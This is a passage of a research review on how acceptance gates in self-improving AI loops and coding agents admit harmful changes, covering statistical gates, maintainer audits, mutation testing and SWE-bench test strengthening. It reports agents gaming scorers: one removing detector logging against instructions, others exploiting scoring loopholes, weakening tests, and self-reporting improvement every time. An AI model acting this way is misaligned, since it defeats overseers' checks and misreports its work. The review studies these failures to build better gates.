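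Reuse may also explain why the Bayes gate didn't help over whole runs. Hu and Tang tested it separately on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, it beat the greedy rule by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. About half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

### An audit with 64 items

A loop's owner can correct the reported gain without changing the acceptance test. Hu and Tang scored only two versions, the starting instruction and the version in place after 19 rounds, on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop nominally uses to score its candidates over 20 rounds.

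The loops' own reports with 16 items were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of h² needs no new evaluations and also removed most of the average bias. The typical error was still 10.7 points, because shrinkage cannot remove errors that all the candidates share.

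An error of 5.7 points is still large, because the true gain in these runs averaged only 6.2 points. The number of items limits how small the error can get. If the two versions differ in correctness on a fifth of all items, the error with 64 items is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 500 items. The audit items also have to be kept out of the loop that selects changes, or they become part of the selection set.

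### PACE and the probability of a false acceptance

An audit corrects the report after the loop has accepted its changes. A statistical test at the gate can instead limit how often the loop accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. An ordinary fixed-sample test is not valid if the gate checks the result after each item and stops when it looks good. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a sequential test, which stays valid no matter when the gate stops.

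The test works like a series of bets. The gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and ignores ties. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each remaining item, bets half its current wealth that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for the usual α of 0.05, and rejects it if the items run out first.

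If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair. Ville's inequality shows that a gambler who starts with 1 and makes such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting such a candidate.

Eight wins in a row bring the wealth to 25.6, which is enough to pass. A candidate with nine wins and eight losses ends with 1.5⁹ × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.15 and fails in nearly every order of wins and losses, although the greedy rule would accept it. But the test doesn't prevent regressions in individual items, since a candidate with 20 wins and three losses ends with a wealth of over 400 and passes.

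The guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a loop tests 100 candidates that are no better than their incumbents, it may still accept up to five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also requires a fixed candidate and fresh items, so it fails if the gate first picks the best of several candidates or reuses items across rounds. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse over a whole loop as an empirical question.

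ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, reusing the same 40 items to evolve their instructions and checking the results on 120 separate ones. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it offered one large improvement. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate items. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction and used about 18% fewer evaluations. Both rules gained 57 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much that five repetitions can't establish a difference in the averages. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE here.

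In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them did not improve results on the separate items. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Under the greedy rule, the largest model lost nothing, even though none of its accepted changes helped, while the smallest lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their main study.

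PACE's main drawback is that it misses small improvements. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction milder, so that removing it added about 18 points, PACE gained 14. With 16 items, PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, so it can rarely accept a change.

### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

A gate could also limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a whole run, but that makes it very strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead presents TRUST, a method that controls the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted changes that lower the true score by ε or more.

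Scores run from 0 to 1. For each task, the gate takes the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, D, and rescales it to Y = (1 + D)/2. A candidate that is exactly ε worse has an average Y of (1 − ε)/2. The evidence starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by

1 + η(Y − u)/u, where u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ.

Here η is the fraction of the current evidence that the gate bets, ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier test, and β is an allowance for the optimism that reusing tasks causes. The gate accepts the candidate when the evidence reaches 1/α.

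Unlike PACE, TRUST changes α from round to round to keep the tests within a total error budget q. With q = 0.30 split equally over 30 rounds, α is 0.01 in the first round, so the evidence has to reach 100. After one acceptance, α rises to 0.02 and the required evidence falls to 50, because a single mistake would now be a smaller fraction of all acceptances. A language model adjusts the shares before each test, giving more to candidates that look promising. Poor adjustments can waste the budget, but the tests still stay within it.

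Gao and colleagues prove that the false evolution rate is at most q if β is large enough to cover the optimism from reuse. They have no method for finding the right β from data, so the owner has to assume a value. With their settings of q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, the guarantee still allows an average of up to 30% of accepted changes to be bad, and a change that lowers the true score by 9 points does not count as bad. Ties count in the candidate's favour, since they are evidence that it is not 10 points worse.

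In practice, TRUST did much better than this limit. Gao and colleagues tested it with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using 200 validation tasks, 300 test tasks, 30 rounds and five repetitions. On average, 45.6% of the changes the greedy rule accepted did not improve the test score, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The largest decline during a run averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

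The difference in final results was much smaller. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, the test score rose by 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with the greedy rule and 22.4 with PACE. The greedy rule came first in two of the six. TRUST accepted only 11 to 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, while the greedy rule accepted 38 to 60%. Two gates that limited the chance of any false acceptance accepted almost nothing and usually produced no improvement. Stricter rules clearly reduce the number of useless changes accepted, but these results and Hu and Tang's leave it in dispute whether they improve the final result of a run.

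### Guarantees about the measured score

The guarantees of PACE and TRUST cover only the measured score. PACE limits the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better on the measured outcome. TRUST defines the true score as the average of the measured score over all tasks, so a "true" improvement is a higher expected value of that metric. The coding agent whose readability fell from 0.90 to 0.60 could therefore pass either test if its measured gain was real and the gate had enough tasks to confirm it. ZayxShawn says that PACE "inherits the dev set's coverage", where the dev set is the items on which the gate scores candidates.

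A stricter test can still protect unmeasured properties indirectly, because it rejects more of the useless changes that could make readability drift downwards.

That protection doesn't cover changes that raise the score by making something unmeasured worse. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate changes have no real effect, and the other ten fix more bugs because they skip tidying the code. The greedy rule accepts about 45 of the 90 by chance, plus the ten. A perfect test of the measured score rejects all 90 and accepts the ten, so every change it accepts makes the code harder to read.

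## What have accepted changes been found to make worse?

Researchers can find out whether real gates accept harmful changes only by checking the accepted changes against a standard that the gate did not apply. They have used software maintainers, language models, simulated customers and stricter scoring programs for these checks.

### Code that passed its tests

The most direct comparison comes from a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a code change, or patch, for each problem, and an automated grader accepts the patch if it passes a set of tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real submissions. Maintainers are the people who decide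 which changes enter a project. The patches dealt with 95 of the problems and were written by five models, the latest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader. The other 31 appear to be an extra sample of patches that had failed.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly depends on the reviewer's judgement. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the share of patches that passed the grader was still 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted share that the maintainers accepted, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

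Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' patches and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or roughly two in five of those that had passed, compared with two in three of the human patches that had passed. The human baseline rests on only 47 patches, so sampling error could put it anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would make the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and widened the gap.

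The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found that more of its passing patches failed at their main purpose. On many problems where earlier models' patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

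Only the patches that broke other code are clearly regressions. A patch that fails at its main purpose may leave the software no worse than before. A badly written patch may help users immediately but make later work harder, like the fall in readability in the coding agent example. The 24-point gap shows how much the tests and the maintainers disagreed, not how many patches made a project worse.

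METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and could not revise their patches after a review, as human developers usually do. It expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers had no automated checks because the patches applied to old versions of the software, but they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. METR found a similar gap when it counted every patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The evidence that the gap grew over time is weak, and the trend was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best available at their release.

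### Newer models and longer projects

METR does not seem to have repeated the study with models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark from Cognition. According to Dr. Web's *Schreibt KI wirklich guten Code?*, more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped to build it and spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before accepting it. The best model passed 13.4% of the hardest tasks, and the leading scores on the two easier levels were 34.3% and 51.8%. These figures suggest that newer models still have difficulty writing acceptable code. They aren't comparable with METR's gap, though, because the failures include both broken code and code that works but is badly written. They also come from a company that sells a coding agent, Devin.

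Some damage appears only when an agent has to build on its own earlier work. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, gives agents 20 problems whose requirements change over a total of 93 stages. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* reports that the code became more repetitive or redundant in 89.8% of runs. In 80% of runs, more of the complexity ended up in functions that were already too complex. Both measures stayed roughly level in 20 projects maintained by people. The article presents this as decay that passing tests can hide, but only 0.5% of solutions met the strict standard for correctness by the last stage, so most of the deteriorating code also had visible faults.

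Human reviewers also accept regressions. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which AI agents reorganised existing code, and found that developers had merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, although they often removed old ones. Some introduced possible security problems that another program, Bandit, detected, and developers merged them without visibly discussing security. Neither a warning nor a maintainer's approval proves whether a change did harm.

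### Validation logic lost in repeated refinement

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied how a program's defences change when a language model revises it ten times. They started with 24 small Python and Java programs, each with its own tests and defences, such as checks on user input. Depending on the run, they asked the model to add features, improve speed, strengthen security or follow a vague request.

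They then compared several gates, with GPT-5-Nano making the revisions. One gate required every test to pass. Another rejected any revision that introduced a new warning from Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known vulnerability patterns without running it. After the last round, Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in accepting or rejecting revisions, reviewed the code for security defects such as missing protections.

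| Gate | Runs that ended with more serious Semgrep warnings | Runs that ended with more defects found by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

With Semgrep as the gate, no run got worse by Semgrep's measure, but the reviewer found more security defects in a fifth of the runs. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and removed a function that validated user input. The database queries were still written in a safe form, so the deletion matched none of Semgrep's patterns. In another, a request for better performance led the model to discard error messages silently. A third revision added a shortcut for administrators that bypassed a permission check.

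Chen and colleagues conclude that the Semgrep gate made this hidden damage more common. They suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and therefore attempts larger changes. But the total number of lines changed was almost the same with the Semgrep gate (71,348) as with no gate (71,998), which gives this explanation little support. Adding tests to the Semgrep gate also brought the rate back to 12.5%, the same as with no gate. The percentages fit 96 runs per gate. That would mean 20 damaged programs with Semgrep and 12 with no gate, a difference that could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that neither tests nor Semgrep reduced the hidden damage in this experiment.

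The full system did reduce hidden damage. Besides running the tests and Semgrep, it limits the size of each change, keeps a list of protective code that revisions must not remove, and passes on lessons from rejected attempts. The experiment does not show which of these additions mattered most, because Chen and colleagues reported the reviewer's findings only for the full system, not for versions with one part removed. With these protections, the system completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 100% when there was no gate. All the figures for hidden damage depend on one language model's reading of the code.

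### Scorers that agents exploited

In other cases, a change raised the score by exploiting how the scorer worked. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program over many generations. One experiment tried to stop the agent from pretending to use tools by writing text that looks like the output of a command it never ran. The system added special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and the scorer counted any of these markers in the model's own text as pretence.

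One version of the agent, node 114, removed the code that logged markers of pretence, although its instructions said not to change the markers. This made the logging worse and bypassed the detector, so the version scored highly without solving the problem. The researchers noticed the exploit and compared node 114 with node 96, which scored 1.67 and partly solved the problem without exploiting the scorer. Node 96's ancestors had improved the logging so that pretence was easier to detect.

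In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports four scorers that were exploited in a system where AI agents search for solutions to research problems. The agents can see one score for each solution, and the search returns the solution with the highest score. For some tasks, the system also scores solutions on hidden data.

One task asked for the smallest AI model that could add two ten-digit numbers. Agents reduced the reported size from five adjustable numbers to one by rewriting the other four as constants, which the scorer did not count. The model worked as well as before, but it was not really any smaller. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, the scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so an unconfirmed code of size 25 that was far from meeting the requirements scored 0.81, higher than the 0.80 given to a confirmed code of size 24.

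The other two cases came from a search for planets in data from the TESS space telescope. A planet that passes in front of its star causes a small dip in the star's brightness. Agents added many false or low-value signals to the catalogue, including glitches recorded as dips of 500 to 1,200%, although no real dip can exceed 100%. When Ganesan tightened the scoring rules, the same catalogue's score fell from 94.5 to 30.5, and its score on hidden data fell from 77.5 to 21.75. The scorer had applied faulty rules to the hidden data too, so hiding the data had not prevented the exploit.

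The revised scorer limited the credit for common types of signal but not for single dips or pairs of dips. One agent pointed this out in its notebook and then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs, after which Ganesan cancelled the session.

In two of the four cases (the adding model and the single and paired dips), the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Across all tasks in the main experiments, 39 of 104 runs beat their starting solution. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from scorer errors that Ganesan later corrected.

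A scorer can also favour worse solutions when nobody exploits it. In a later experiment, an agent wrote the scorer for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two values and put them in order. Fewer steps are better, and the best known network for 31 inputs has 180. The scorer mistakenly gave longer networks higher scores, so adding one useless step to the best known network would have raised its score. An automatic test on known examples, an audit by another agent and an independent check of the final result all missed the error, because they tested whether a network sorted correctly but not whether the better network scored higher. The error did no harm because the search ended with the 180-step network it had started from.

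### Gains that come at a price

A change can also bring a real improvement on the measured task while making something else worse. The Infinity Machine could edit its own harness, and in one case it wrote four pieces of advice based on earlier runs, such as not to repeat failed searches. With this advice, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on a held-out group. The greedy rule would have accepted the new version. But the advice made the agent run more experiments, which raised its cost to 2.02 times the incumbent's. The gate's limit was 1.5 times, so it rejected the new version.

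This gate detected the loss only because cost was one of its metrics. Ganesan adds that the gain was small enough to be noise, and that a person should decide whether such a gain would justify double the cost. Whoever set the limit of 1.5 had in effect already made that decision.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, report a case in which the metric did not measure the harm a change would do. They had an AI agent edit a website's sign-up pages. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features of the pages, including their size, the length of the text, the number of steps and whether there was a clear prompt to sign up. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted the change as an improvement because sign-ups rose by 7. A language model judging the changes rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts.

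An acceptance test that used only the simulator would have accepted the change. The harm is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it, because the simulator could not represent fake accounts or mistyped addresses. How serious the harm would be depends on what the website uses the addresses for.

The language model's judgement had the opposite weakness. It identified why a website's owner might want verified addresses, but it could not reliably predict how a change would affect sign-ups. In the runs where the model decided which changes to accept, the reported rates correspond to accepting 5 of 8 changes that raised sign-ups and 4 of 10 that lowered them. One of those 4, a redesigned landing page with a list of benefits, reduced sign-ups by 23. By the simulator's measure, the model was wrong to reject the removal of email verification, though many website owners would agree with the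 rejection.

Park and Choi also tested a gate that relied on the agent's own report. The agent claimed an improvement every time, so this gate accepted all 18 changes. On average, sign-ups peaked at 95 and then fell to 77 as harmful changes accumulated. The experiment was small, with three runs of six changes for each gate. The judge did much better on a second task, which had written requirements that the judge could check in the files. It accepted no unproductive changes there.

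### Telling the causes apart

These losses can have at least three causes, each with a different remedy. If the generator exploits the scorer, developers need to correct or protect the scorer. If it gives up quality for a higher score, they need to measure what the system loses. If it makes an ordinary mistake that the tests miss, they need a test that would catch it.

Two checks would help to separate the causes. The owner can first score the change again with a corrected or independent measure of the same task. If the gain disappears, it came from a flaw in the scorer or from noise. If the gain remains, the owner can restore whatever the change damaged and repeat the test. A smaller gain this time suggests a trade-off, but an unchanged gain suggests that the damage was a separate mistake. For example, if someone restores a deleted validation function and the program is just as fast as before,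 the speedup did not depend on the deletion.

None of the studies carried out both checks, but some of them contain other evidence about the cause.

| Accepted or high-scoring change | Evidence about the cause | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the adding model rewritten as constants | A stricter count removed the gain, and the agents disclosed the loophole | Targeting the scorer |
| Single and paired dips submitted as planets | The agent wrote down its plan to collect the extra credit | Targeting the scorer |
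| Marker logging removed | The change bypassed the detector and went against instructions | Targeting the scorer, though the motive is less certain |
| Near-miss quantum code | The formula rewarded it, but the agent stated no plan to exploit this | A flawed scorer, with the motive unknown |
| Email verification removed | The missing step itself raised simulated sign-ups | Trade-off |
| Validation function deleted | The model was trying to simplify the code, and similar losses occurred without a gate | Ordinary mistake |
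| Patches rejected by maintainers | The reviews recorded the faults but not how they arose | Unknown |

The motive is uncertain even for the removed logging. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which could have been an ordinary rewrite. But *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that such exploits were more common when the agent could see the functions that detected pretence. Hiding those functions should not affect ordinary mistakes, so this comparison is better evidence than any single edit that the agent was targeting them.

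A generator cannot target a gate that doesn't exist, so runs without a gate are also a useful comparison. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 12.5% of these runs ended with more hidden security defects. Targeting could explain at most the extra damage in the runs with a gate, and that increase may be due to chance. Similarly, in the sign-up experiment, 56% of the changes the agent proposed under each of the three gates were harmful or useless, but the gates differed in how many of these they accepted.

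The maintainers' reviews cannot show why a patch is badly written. The agent might have written special cases for the tests, saved effort by ignoring the project's conventions, or not known them. Comparing results on visible and hidden tests, as the benchmark SpecBench does, can help identify the special cases. To tell a trade-off from a lack of knowledge, researchers could ask the agent to revise the patch after a review, then check whether it still passes the tests and how much extra work the revision took.

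## How can one tell what a set of metrics misses?

Metric coverage is the share of the ways a system could get worse that a set of metrics would detect. Nobody can calculate it, because there is no complete list of those ways. Engineers instead use a list they can write down, such as the lines of a program or a set of deliberately planted faults, and measure how much of it their tests cover. The result is informative only to the extent that the list reflects how the system could get worse in real use. For example, if tests catch nine of ten listed faults but the tenth causes most of the failures in real use, a figure of 90% is misleading.

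### Code coverage

The most common estimate is code coverage, the share of a program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts executable lines, and decision coverage counts the branches the program can take. Modified condition coverage is stricter and requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions.

Low coverage reveals gaps, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run, but high coverage is less informative, because a line can run without any test checking what it does. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that applies rules to incoming mail. The tests ran the function, but they still passed when the benchmark replaced its whole body with an instruction to return 0, because GPT-5.4 had picked a situation in which the function has nothing to do.

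In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test suites from the tests of five large Java programs and measured each suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected. Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 means the two rankings match exactly). But those suites also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower and varied greatly between programs. It fell to about zero for Joda Time, a date library, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. They concluded that coverage helps to find untested code but is a poor target.

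Holmes later co-wrote a reanalysis more favorable to coverage. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, argue that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading, because developers write tests to exercise more of the program and the suite grows as a result. For 231 real faults, the team built suites by adding a test only if it raised coverage, and compared them with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Once coverage could not rise any more, choosing tests that caught more planted faults improved detection further. Coverage still missed a lot, though. Many suites that detected a fault no longer did so after the team removed tests without changing coverage.

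For tests written by language models, the value of coverage depends on whether the existing code is correct. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, using both the buggy and the repaired version of each. Some coverage measures helped to show which models wrote better tests when the models worked from correct code and the aim was to catch later mistakes. Coverage was not a reliable guide to whether the tests would expose a bug already in the code. A model that writes tests from faulty code can easily record the fault as the expected behaviour. In an acceptance gate, coverage is therefore more useful for detecting regressions than for finding faults already in the existing code.

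### Planted faults

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults as well as whether they run the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These altered copies are called mutants, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. They are called equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

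mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a shop's program approves a refund if the customer asks within 30 days and the shop has not already paid it. One test checks that the program approves a request after 10 days, and another checks that it rejects a request after 40 days. In both tests, the shop has not yet paid the refund. Together they run the whole rule and produce both outcomes, so statement and decision coverage are 100%. A tool then creates six mutants.

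| Change to the rule | Do the two tests kill it? | Request that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "days ≤ 30" becomes "days ≥ 30" | Yes | 10 days, unpaid |
| "and" becomes "or" | Yes | 40 days, unpaid |
| "days ≤ 30" becomes "days < 30" | No | 30 days, unpaid |
| "days ≤ 30" becomes "days ≤ 31" | No | 31 days, unpaid |
| The check for an earlier payment disappears | No | 10 days, already paid |
| "days ≤ 30" becomes "days < 31" | No | None, if days are whole numbers |

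The last mutant is equivalent, so the score is 2/(6 − 1) = 40%. The surviving mutants also show which tests to write. Adding the requests in rows three to five as tests raises the score to 100%.

If nobody recognises the equivalent mutant, the score can never exceed 5/6, or 83%, and someone may waste time looking for a test that doesn't exist. No general procedure can decide whether any given mutant is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes used a common shortcut and counted every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent, which was up to 35% of the program's mutants. This allows fair comparisons between parts of the suite, but it gives the full suite a perfect score by definition, so it can't reveal what that suite misses. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) uses an AI agent to judge equivalence, and reports results in which "unsure" counts as equivalent.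 Wrongly judging a mutant equivalent hides a gap in the tests, because nobody will write a test to catch that mutant.

Researchers also disagree about how well small changes represent real faults, which can involve many lines or several features. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, most test suites that were reduced without lowering their mutation score still detected the real fault, so mutation score was a better guide than coverage.

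### Mutation testing of AI-written tests

A mutation score is an average, so it can hide weaknesses just as a gate's aggregate score can. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. On average, the tests that ran covered over 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 35% of null (missing) values, 39% of empty inputs and 24% of negative numbers. Error-handling code scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a measure of whether the tests would detect changes to it. A suite could have a mutation score of 90% and still never test a null value. Reporting the score separately for each kind of input or code makes such gaps visible.

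An agent that can run its own tests may also weaken them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compares AI-written tests with reference tests where simple stand-ins replace other parts of the program. On Java code, the deliberately introduced faults detected by the best standalone models' tests overlapped with those detected by the reference tests by up to 91%. For coding agents, the overlap was only 60 to 71%. The paper suggests that the agents sometimes got a failing test to run by loosening or dropping its checks, such as those on how often one component should call another. If a gate lets the same agent edit both the program and its tests, a higher pass rate may come from weakened tests.

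The method also works on agents themselves. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) plants faults in systems of cooperating agents. One type of mutant makes a tool return an error or garbled data, and the test must check whether the agent recovers. Here too, test suites with high coverage did not necessarily have high mutation scores. An engineer can test a harness the same way by removing one safeguard at a time and checking whether any test fails.

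Surviving mutants can guide new tests. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the original tests killed 1,031 of 1,688 mutants, or 61%. AI agents then wrote tests aimed at the survivors, and the combined suite killed 1,620, or 96%. The new tests closed real gaps, but the agents wrote them to kill those particular mutants, so the 96% score probably overstates how many other faults the suite would catch. A fresh set of mutants that the agents had not seen would give a fairer estimate.

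### Re-scoring patches that had already passed

One can also find out what a gate misses by strengthening its tests and running them on changes that have already passed. Two projects did this for SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, and ran them on both the AI agents' patches and the human-written reference patch for each problem. Two of the researchers examined every case in which an agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. One problem in Seaborn, a charting library, required a function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test left out values in both inputs at once, so it accepted a patch that crashed when only one was incomplete. The researchers found 345 wrongly accepted patches across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. A gate can miss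 a failure even when it has the right test. The researchers found some of the 345 patches by repairing the program that reads the test logs, which had been misidentifying some of the tests.

The successor, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), searched much harder. A language model first wrote new tests, including some for relevant code that the existing ones didn't run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added tests to reject any that also passed the new ones. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

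The project's first batch of new tests overturned at least one accepted patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests aimed at uncovered code raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at plausible wrong patches raised it to 251. Most of the gaps found after the first batch were therefore in code that the tests already ran but did not check closely enough.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. In 53 problems, the new tests at first required details of the reference patch that a correct solution didn't need. The researchers found these tests by hand and corrected them. Excluding those problems reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105, about 1%. The number of errors found depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested, and even the stronger tests cannot detect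 the poor code quality that the maintainers in METR's study objected to.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, looked for mistakes in both directions. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 to be. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

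Only some of the tasks counted in that figure let bad work through. Besides weak tests, it includes tests that demand details the task never mentioned, instructions that leave out a requirement, and instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. Those three faults mainly cause correct or reasonable work to fail. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and an incomplete solution could pass. The agents' review put the share at 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. A gate's two error rates should be reported separately, because overly strict tests block improvements while weak tests admit regressions.

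The audit's estimate for weak tests may be too low because the reviewers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the agents' pass rates fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. But they chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so their sample does not represent the whole benchmark either.

### Subgroups that the average hides

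Even when a test set includes every important kind of case, an average score can hide poor results on some of them. In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. Their best-known example is software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in the data already had a chest drain, which treats the condition and is visible on the image. Software can do well on these patients and worse on untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

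Suppose a test set has 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 from patients treated with a drain and 20 from untreated patients. The incumbent detects 76 of the treated cases and 10 of the untreated ones, for a total of 86. A candidate detects 80 and 8, for a total of 88. The greedy rule accepts the candidate, although the detection rate for untreated patients has fallen from 50% to 40%. The gate can't detect this drop because the labels record only whether a lung has collapsed. Someone has to think of the drain and label the images for it before the gate can score the two groups separately.

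In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) looks for a similar problem in website experiments, where companies use an early measure such as visits in place of a slower one such as purchases. The method checks whether the overall effect on the early measure has the same sign as the long-term effect, then counts the user segments in which the early effect has the opposite sign. Amudala built 50 simulated experiments from advertising data and 30 from a video service's data. The best early measures agreed with the long-term result in 100% of the advertising experiments and 97% of the video ones. But in 13% of advertising segments and 68% of video segments, the early effect had the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

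Both results are weaker than they look. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones, so a rule that accepted every change would have been as accurate as the early measures. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether those measures can identify a harmful change. The problem with the segment figures is that PROXIMA compares each segment's early effect with the long-term effect on all users. If a change drives away the most active users, an early decline in that segment is a correct warning, but PROXIMA counts it as an error. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, because the method doesn't account for noise across many small segments. A better check would compare early and long-term effects within the same segment.

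Splitting a test set into smaller groups soon leaves too few cases in each to draw reliable conclusions. Five yes-or-no features define 32 groups, so a test set of 640 cases has an average of 20 per group. In the X-ray example, a drop from 10 detections to 8 in a group of 20 could easily be due to chance.

### How many tests a rare harm requires

Rare harms pose the same difficulty in a more extreme form. If a candidate does some harm on a fraction p of tasks, and the gate tests it on n independent tasks, the chance of seeing the harm at least once is

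1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent pays a refund twice in 0.5% of requests. If the gate tests 40 requests, the chance that none of them has a double payment is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. Yet a shop with 10,000 requests a day would make about 50 double payments daily. The gate would need to test 598 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

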